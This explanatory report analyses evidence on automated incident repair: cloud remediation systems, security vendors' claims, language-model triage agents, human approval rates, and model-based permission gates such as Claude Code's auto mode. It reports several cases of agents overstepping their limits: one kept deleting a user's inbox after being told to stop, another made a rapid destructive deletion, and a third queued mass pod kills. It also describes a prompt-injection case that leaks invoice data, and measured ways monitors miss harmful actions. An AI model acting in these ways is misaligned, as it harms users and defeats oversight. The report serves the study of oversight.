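Microsoft replaced Narya in 2024 with a broader system, Azure Failure Prediction & Detection, which uses a more refined bandit that takes the circumstances of each case into account. Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues report in *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* that the new system reduced reboots by a further 36 per cent or more. This figure is harder to interpret than Narya's 26 per cent because they don't give the period or describe the comparison. When Azure cannot migrate a virtual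 machine, it now asks the customer to move the machine before a deadline. This also interrupts the customer but may not count as a reboot.

### When a faulty link is better left alone

Data-centre networks usually have several routes between any two servers, so operators can often switch off a faulty link and repair it later. *NetPilot*, by Wu, Turner and colleagues, automated this in 2012. It lists the parts that might be at fault and estimates the effect of switching off or restarting each one. It discards the actions that look unsafe, then tries the others in turn and reverses any that don't help.

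Operators needed a median of two hours to limit the effects of a serious failure, and NetPilot reduced this to 20 minutes. The two hours came from records of real incidents, but the researchers tested NetPilot on a trial network and in simulations. They also found that, more than 90 per cent of the time, operators at one production data centre could have switched off almost any single link without pushing another above 90 per cent of its capacity. But about a third of serious failures were configuration errors across several switches, which no restart or shutdown would fix.

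To judge whether an action was safe, NetPilot estimated how many servers would stay connected, how many packets (small units of data) the network would lose and how busy the busiest link would be. Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Performance Impact of Network Failures in Public Clouds*, show that these measures can favour an action that makes the service worse for users. In their example, a link corrupts about one packet in 100,000. Later, someone cuts another link. The table gives the speed that 99 per cent of connections exceed, in megabits per second:

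| Situation | Action | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| One slightly faulty link | Switch it off | 3.6 |
| | Leave it on | 14.2 |
| A second link is cut while the faulty one is off | Do nothing more | 2.7 |
| | Steer some traffic away from busy links | 3.2 |
| | Switch the faulty link back on | 14.2 |

Switching off the faulty link cuts the speed by three-quarters, because its traffic crowds onto the remaining links. The cloud provider's guide would have recommended it, since its rule is to disable any link that loses more than about one packet in a million if enough others remain. NetPilot would also have disabled the link. If the link corrupted one packet in 100, switching it off might be the right choice.

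Namyar and colleagues built SWARM, which estimates how an action would affect users before anyone takes it. An operator gives it the network's layout, the known faults, statistics on normal traffic and a list of possible actions, including doing nothing and undoing an earlier action. SWARM generates many plausible patterns of traffic and routes. For each action, it estimates how fast large transfers would run and how long small ones would take, recalculating as transfers start and finish. It then ranks the actions by the measure the operator considers most important. This takes up to five minutes for a network of 16,000 servers.

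In tests with two faulty links, SWARM chose to take no action in more than 35 per cent of cases. Its choice was never more than 9 per cent worse than the best available action for common faults, or 29 per cent worse for complicated ones. The paper also claims a 793-fold improvement over the next best method. This compares worst cases, in which SWARM's choice made small transfers 0.1 per cent slower than necessary and the other method's choice made them 79.3 per cent slower. The other method's slowdown is large in itself, but the ratio is so high mainly because SWARM's slowdown is close to zero.

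The researchers ran most of these tests on an emulated network, with traffic and link speeds reduced 120-fold, and some on a small set of real switches. The faults and traffic statistics came from a large cloud provider, but the results did not come from its customers. *Enhancing Network Failure Mitigation with Performance-Aware Ranking* (Namyar, Ghavidel and colleagues, 2025) is a later version of the work.

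Leaving a faulty link on can also be the wrong choice. Some newer networks spread the packets of each transfer over all available links. Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues (2025) calculate that in such a network, one noisy link out of about 2,000 would corrupt around 3 per cent of the packets in every sizeable transfer to the affected group of servers. This would slow the transfers greatly, so the network should stop using the link as soon as possible. A rule that handled such a fault well on an older network could therefore do harm after an upgrade.

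### What security companies count

Security companies publish much less about their errors. Microsoft claims 99 per cent precision for Defender's automatic isolation, which is the standard that its verdicts must meet. To work out how many healthy devices Defender isolates, customers would also need to know how many isolations it carries out. Isolation can be needless even when the verdict is correct, for example if deleting one file would have stopped the attack. The figure also covers only devices, so it doesn't show how often Defender wrongly locks people out of their accounts.

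Blackpoint Cyber claims an average time of under two minutes and a best time of 21 seconds for containing an attack on an account, according to Help Net Security. Neither figure shows how often the agent locks out legitimate users. If Blackpoint counted a needless lockout as a contained threat, a quick one would improve the average.

Blackpoint trained the agent partly on its analysts' past decisions and says it keeps checking that the agent acts to contain a threat only when confidence is high. If Blackpoint checks this by comparing the agent's decisions with its analysts', it will count a mistaken lockout as correct whenever an analyst would have made the same mistake.

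Small error rates add up across many accounts. Suppose a service watches a million accounts, and each month it locks 300 to stop real break-ins and wrongly locks one in every 10,000. It then makes 100 needless lockouts a month, a quarter of all its lockouts, however quickly it acts.

A security company could count needless lockouts fairly easily by recording how many accounts it unlocks after finding no sign of an intruder. This would miss cases that nobody investigated, but it would be better than publishing only how fast the company responds. Microsoft's experiments with Narya would be harder to copy, because leaving a random half of suspected break-ins alone would expose customers to theft. For weak alerts, however, a company could randomly assign either a full lockout or a milder response, such as asking the user to log in again, and compare the results.

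### Language models that investigate incidents

Companies that use language-model agents in operations have mostly published figures on how well the agents investigate incidents, not on the results of the repairs they carry out. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), one of the more detailed accounts, comes from AWS and describes an agent that investigates alarms for the service behind the coding tool Kiro. The agent runs on Kiro, which was involved in the disputed outage of December 2025, but it has read-only access to the AWS accounts it examines.

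When an alarm creates a ticket, a program starts a separate session of the agent. The agent sees an index of 107 playbooks, opens the one that matches the alarm, and searches logs and other records. It sends difficult judgements to models from three companies and collects more evidence if their answers differ. It then posts its findings on the ticket, linking each claim to the query behind it, and an engineer decides what to do.

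Somarouthu reports that 96.9 per cent of the agent's tool calls only read information. Most of its work is therefore safe, but the percentage doesn't measure how much damage the other calls could do. An agent that made 999 harmless queries and then ran `terraform destroy` would have a read share of 99.9 per cent. At the reported rate, about six calls in a 200-call investigation would do something other than read. Somarouthu says that such calls "can be gated", meaning that the system can block them or require approval. The read-only accounts are better evidence of safety, because they limit what the agent can damage whichever calls it makes.

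In the main example, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because responses from a model were stalling. The agent posted its diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It had ruled out several explanations but still named two possible causes, a bug in production or a problem with scaling capacity. That short list gave the engineer a useful starting point, but an agent with permission to make repairs would have needed to know which cause was correct, because undoing a faulty release would not fix a capacity shortage.

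A week earlier, another alarm had looked like a capacity shortage affecting a whole model. The agent matched each error to the part of the service that had handled the request, and found that 96.5 per cent came from two parts. The cause was uneven quotas, which exposed a bug in another system. Adding capacity everywhere would not have addressed the cause. Both examples are successes that AWS chose to publish, and Somarouthu doesn't report how often the agent's diagnoses are wrong.

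The agent also stores engineers' corrections and uses them in every later session. Somarouthu admits that this process once accepted any pending text. A bad correction may be worse than a bad diagnosis because it can mislead thousands of later investigations.

Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, is more cautious about his own company's model. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026), he finds Claude extremely good at reading logs but weak at telling causes from correlations, and says it can't replace human judgement in incidents. This is one engineer's experience, not a measurement, but he has little commercial reason to understate what Claude can do. The weakness he describes could easily lead to a needless repair. For example, if errors start just after a new release because a sale has brought in more customers, an agent that blames the release will roll it back and leave the overload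 in place.

Business News This Week carries ResolveAI's announcement of SRE-1, a model trained to find the causes of production alerts. ResolveAI tested it on 49 difficult live cases, with five attempts at each. Training raised the share of successful attempts from 6.9 to 38.8 per cent. Combining five investigations made SRE-1 about as accurate as the strongest general model the company tested, at lower cost. Because the test covered only 49 cases, the true success rate on similar incidents could be more than ten percentage points higher or lower.

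The same announcement says that customers see "up to 95%" accuracy. The 38.8 per cent figure is an average for one model on hard cases, while 95 per cent is the best result that any customer reported for the complete product, so the two are compatible. Neither is a good estimate of a new customer's accuracy on ordinary alerts. ResolveAI also tested the complete product on 178 alerts and says it solved about twice as many as general coding agents, but the announcement doesn't give the number solved.

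A Salesforce engineer says in the announcement that the product closed more than 70 per cent of his team's alerts during a "dark launch". In ResolveAI's trials, the product only records what it would have done, so the 70 per cent probably includes no actual repairs. ResolveAI has not published a count of repairs that failed or made things worse, though it should be able to produce one, because it says its agent checks each repair and watches until the service has recovered.

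### How diagnosis limits automatic repair

An agent can carry out a repair perfectly and still do no good if it has misunderstood the fault. Suppose that a correct automatic repair saves $8,000 compared with waiting for an engineer. Each repair costs $1,000 in disruption, and a repair for the wrong fault adds $3,000 by delaying the right one. If a is the chance that the diagnosis is correct, the expected gain from letting the agent act is

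$8,000a − $1,000 − $3,000(1 − a)

The table applies this to ResolveAI's published scores. The last column shows what the agent would save if neither its repairs nor its mistakes did any harm.

| Chance of a correct diagnosis | Expected gain | Gain if repairs and mistakes did no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9% | −$3,241 | $552 |
| 38.8% | $268 | $3,104 |
| 95% | $6,450 | $7,600 |
| 100% | $7,000 | $8,000 |

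If its diagnoses are right 38.8 per cent of the time, even an agent that never did any harm would save less than $3,200 of the possible $8,000 on average. Better undo tools and gentler repairs can't raise that limit, because they don't help the agent find the fault. With the costs included, the agent should act only if its diagnosis has more than a 36.4 per cent chance of being right. A wrong repair may also do more damage on difficult incidents. If the damage were $10,000 instead of $3,000, acting on a diagnosis with a 38.8 per cent chance of being right would lose about $4,000 on average.

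An agent's average accuracy can hide poor performance on difficult faults. If 80 per cent of a company's alerts are routine and the agent diagnoses 95 per cent of those correctly, its overall accuracy is about 84 per cent even if it diagnoses only 38.8 per cent of the rest correctly. The company should let the agent repair the routine faults and have it send the difficult ones to an engineer with the evidence it has found.

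The limit is weaker for repairs that work on many different faults. The agents in SREGym fixed some faults that they had misdiagnosed. Narya and NetPilot also act without knowing the exact cause, and often they have to. *Deoxys* (2024), a study of repairs to unhealthy cloud servers, notes that finding the root cause can take hours or days, too long to leave customers' machines offline. Moving a virtual machine to a healthy node protects the customer whether the old node has a bad disk or bad memory, whereas changing a firewall rule or rolling back a release helps only if that rule or release caused the fault.

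## Evidence on human approval, and official guidance

Sending a difficult fault to an engineer prevents damage only if the engineer notices a bad repair and answers in time. Much of the evidence on whether people do this comes from Anthropic, which studied users of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic can observe far more of these decisions than any outsider. But it also has a commercial interest in the result, because it published its most striking figures while announcing that an automatic check would replace human approval as the default for individual and team subscribers.

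### How often people say yes

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93 per cent. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of requests if one in 100 were dangerous.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but they sometimes do so as a matter of taste, so this comparison doesn't prove carelessness either. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point turned off permission requests or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with requests turned off.

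### Approving without reading

Anthropic tested people's attention more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked in a practice environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

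The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Warning fatigue would produce such a fall, but it can't be the main reason testers approved the dangerous command, because about five in six did so even early on. The practice environment may matter more, since the testers had no code or customers of their own to lose. An engineer approving a change to a live payment server would probably check more carefully, but the experiment can't show how much more.

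Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement, may also have played a part. The experiment can't separate it from plain inattention, because no group of testers saw the same commands from a human colleague. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked, which matters because a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

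The testers were a poor second line of defence too. They refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through.

If engineers behaved like these testers, approval would be worth its cost much less often. In the earlier example, a question costs $500 and 1 per cent of actions are harmful. If the engineer catches every harmful action, approval saves money when a harmful action costs more than $50,000. If the engineer catches 13.6 per cent of them, that threshold rises to about $368,000.

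Inattentive approval also undermines the track records that companies use to decide when an agent can work alone. Taneja and Weber criticise a flat rule of ten approvals in a row. An agent that proposed a dangerous command every time would still have a 23 per cent chance of meeting that rule if each request had the testers' 86.4 per cent chance of approval. At the approval rate found after 50 requests, the chance would be 60 per cent.

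For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about their permission decisions. The practitioners said they were more comfortable with limited, low-risk access than with destructive or privileged actions. These are self-reports, and the testers' behaviour suggests that some practitioners would still approve a destructive command if it appeared among enough routine ones. The researchers likewise warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may reflect fatigue.

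Anthropic also looked at real use between May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety software had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Another limitation is that a language model graded the sessions.

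### Approving without the information needed to judge

An attentive engineer can still approve a harmful action if the request doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of file damage by agents and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effects (the two groups must overlap, since they add up to 111). A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains.

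Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much better people decide with more information. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report and then ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

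The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four versions of the request. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions.

| What the request showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
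| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the same facts around the consequence may have helped further, but that difference could be due to chance. Even with the best version, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the harmful actions. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, they did no better with that version than with the log. Repairs to live systems often involve such chains, as when an agent deletes "duplicates" from a list that it replaced ten minutes earlier.

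Better requests take longer to read. Suppose that one request in 100 is harmful and that people decide as they did in this study. Compared with the short description, the best version would take roughly an hour and a half of extra reading for each additional harmful action it stopped, and people would refuse about 19 more harmless actions. That is worthwhile if the harmful action would delete a customer database, but not if it would overwrite a scratch file. Results in practice would probably be worse, because people who see one harmful request in 100 are likely to be less alert than volunteers who see one every other time.

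People may judge alerts better when they investigate for themselves. The five log analysts who outperformed the automated agents in Nyberg and colleagues' cyber-range test started from the evidence, while an approver usually starts from the agent's conclusion.

### Answering too late

None of these experiments put an attacker on the network while people were deciding, so they show how long a decision takes but not how much harm the delay causes. The decision itself is fairly quick. At QNET, where Defender took 128 seconds to isolate a device, an engineer who took 33 seconds to approve would have added about a quarter to that time. An engineer who took an hour to reach a computer would have made the response take about 29 times as long. Companies can therefore save more time by having someone on duty than by shortening the approval request.

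Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic sees this as a move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

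Monitoring works well on a long programming task, where a mistake wastes some time, but it can't stop a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes another case, in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop.

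### Letting a model approve

Auto mode is meant to avoid all three problems by having a second language model make approval decisions during the session. Claude Code can read files and edit those in its project without any check. For most other actions, including shell commands, the second model decides based on the user's messages and the agent's commands. It isn't given the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision.

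The check has a fast first pass that blocks anything doubtful and a slower second pass that rechecks what the first one blocked. In Anthropic's tests, the second pass cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent, but raised the share of harmful actions let through from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

The 17 per cent comes from 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

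In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts for operations work. Each prompt made the user's goal clear but left the target, the blast radius or the level of risk vague.

| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, actions by its own employees' agents | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, commands shown to the paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
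| Ji and colleagues, actions that the model checked | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions that changed something | 81.0% | Not reported |

More than a third of the actions in this test were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. On clean-up tasks, agents that lacked the usual command-line tool instead edited the files that record a system's state, and auto mode did not block 92.9 per cent of harmful actions.

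Ji and colleagues say that their results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the two sets of tasks are so different. Their test dates from April, and Anthropic has since given the model more information about its surroundings. But an agent that repairs live systems will probably face more tasks like theirs than like Anthropic's, because people seldom specify the blast radius during an incident. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the check may allow a risky action if Claude doesn't know enough about the user's environment. For example, a command to isolate a server would look safe if Claude didn't know that the server hosts 40 virtual machines.

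Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, try to close this gap by judging commands on their effects instead of their text. For example, `make clean && make` deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a settings file. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and records the files it changes, the secrets it reads and the connections it attempts. A language model compares these effects with the user's task, and Caper then keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

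On a benchmark of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7 per cent of runs with Caper and in 14.8 to 21.2 per cent with six other systems. On tasks that hid the harm inside a tool, it occurred in 7.8 per cent of runs with Caper and 35.3 to 94.1 per cent with the others. Caper blocked only 1 per cent of the harmless counterparts of those tasks. But it can undo only what happens inside its own container, so it keeps outside connections switched off. It could test a repair script but could not rehearse isolating a production server, because the effects would all be outside the container.

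The coding tool Cursor has a similar automatic check. Its makers say it blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews and that about 7 per cent of chats include an interruption. These figures show that the check rarely bothers users, but they don't measure how often its decisions are correct.

### When blocking is the costly mistake

Wrongly blocking an agent's action usually does little harm in ordinary programming. Anthropic says it usually leads to a single retry, because the agent looks for another way. On the payment server, if there really is an intruder, blocking isolation leaves the thief connected. By the earlier figures, the company would lose the $360,000 that isolation would have saved, unless the agent found another way to contain the theft.

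Auto mode's standard rules block changes to shared resources that the agent did not create, which would include many containment actions. These rules are sensible for a coding agent, but in an incident they risk missing necessary actions in order to avoid needless ones. A company that used such rules for a containment agent would need to write exceptions for the isolations it wants to allow.

Automatic checks can also prevent large losses. Anthropic reports that an internal Claude session tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

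Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although people in one experiment caught just 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. The advice makes more sense if approval requests are rare and show the likely consequences, since reviewers would then have fewer routine requests to answer and more information for deciding.

Whether irreversible actions are rare depends on the kind of work. Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and Claude classified 0.8 per cent of them as irreversible. An agent that requested approval only before irreversible actions would do so about once every 125 actions, which seems infrequent enough for a person to read each request properly. Claude also classified 73 per cent of the actions as having some human involvement, but Anthropic considers this an upper bound because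 Claude sometimes reported involvement where there was none.

The sample is a limited guide to live systems. Nearly half of it was software engineering, and Claude judged each action separately and couldn't distinguish production work from tests. The 0.8 per cent figure also leaves out disruptive but reversible actions, such as isolating systems and locking accounts.

### Rules that people set in advance

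Yan's experiment shows how pre-authorisation can fail. In it, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading bank records or permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond what the user had asked for.

One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions a model passed on to them, which included all seven excessive ones. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

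| | Decided every action | Model chose what to ask | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

People who set rules blocked the fewest excessive actions, mainly because they rarely decided anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Writing the rules may have made them feel safer, but that is a guess. The "never" rules stopped all 31 actions they covered.

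The tasks were everyday ones rather than server repairs, and the extra actions were often mild. Yan also added some participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended. But a company would face the same basic problem, because if its policy on isolating servers is "ask", it still has to find someone to ask during the attack.

### What security staff say

The widely repeated figure that 91 per cent of security practitioners plan to give AI more autonomy in 2027 comes from the Security Hype Check, a survey of 70 security leaders and practitioners, so it represents about 64 people. Tines, a company that sells automation to security teams, ran the survey and described the results in *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn't* (2026), sponsored content published by Cybersecurity Dive. Tines cautions that the findings describe the respondents and not the industry.

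Giving AI more autonomy does not necessarily mean using it for more containment. Sixty-four per cent of respondents used AI to detect threats, but only 26 per cent used it for containment, such as isolating a machine or disabling an account. Because the sample was so small, the 26 per cent figure could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. It also doesn't measure how many of those teams let AI act without approval. Only 9 per cent of respondents described their AI as heavily integrated, with autonomy to act on some decisions.

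Tines explains the gap with an example much like the payment server, in which an agent recommends disabling an account that supports payment processing. A risk score can't show whether that will pause a background task or stop customers from buying anything. Tines argues that many companies have never agreed how much disruption they will accept, and that the security team and the owners of the service should decide this together, along with what happens when the approver is unavailable. This advice helps sell Tines' products, but it fits the evidence, since an engineer with closer attention and a better display still wouldn't know how much lost business the company will accept.

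### What the official guidance asks for

*CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA described intrusions across government and critical infrastructure in December 2026 and urged tighter access controls and advance authorisation. Advance authorisation saves the time it takes to find an approver, whether the defender is a person or an AI agent. CISA's advice therefore supports deciding early, but not necessarily letting AI act on the decision. The advice is guidance, unlike the formal directives CISA uses to bind federal civilian agencies.

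In October, NIST, CISA and the NSA listed ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent is itself the threat, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). Stopping an agent is also a containment action, and it can cause collateral damage. For instance, stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the company with two incomplete copies.

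Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is law, but its duties do not apply yet. It will require makers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse their output, and stop them in a safe state. It won't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

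Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it doesn't mention the cost of an outage. Its aim would clearly cover an outage at a hospital, but probably not lost sales at a shop. The high-risk category includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but the Act's preamble excludes components that serve only cybersecurity, so Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to most containment agents.

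NIST's voluntary 2025 incident response guide comes closest to addressing disruption. It advises organisations to weigh disruption before starting recovery work, but sets no threshold for it.

CISA's push for speed conflicts with any policy that makes an agent wait for approval each time. It conflicts much less with Article 14, because a person can override, reverse or stop an action without having approved it beforehand. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic similarly argues against requiring people to approve every action and in favour of making sure they can intervene. The argument suits Anthropic's business, but the experiments with testers and volunteers give it some support.

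### Acting first, with a person to follow up

A company can satisfy both demands by approving a reversible action in advance and having a person review it soon afterwards. For the payment server, that means isolating it for up to an hour and paging an engineer at the same time. The earlier calculations supported this unless an intruder was unlikely.

Once the agent has isolated the server, an intruder can no longer use the connection, so the engineer has more time to collect information. An engineer who confirms the isolation without reviewing it still does harm if the server is healthy, because it stays offline, but that harm grows by the hour and someone can end it by reconnecting the server.

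The arrangement works only if the action is as narrow and reversible as the company believed when approving it. An agent that isolates the wrong server, or a server that hosts many others, will still have permission to do so. Deletions don't fit the arrangement unless a tested copy exists, so a person still has to approve any deletion without one.

The rule must also cover the case where the engineer doesn't answer within the hour. Reconnecting the server automatically may let an intruder back in, but if it stays offline, a false alarm at midnight can stop payments until morning. The company has to decide what the agent will do before an incident happens. For example, the agent could reconnect the server if it has found a harmless explanation by then, and otherwise page a second engineer.
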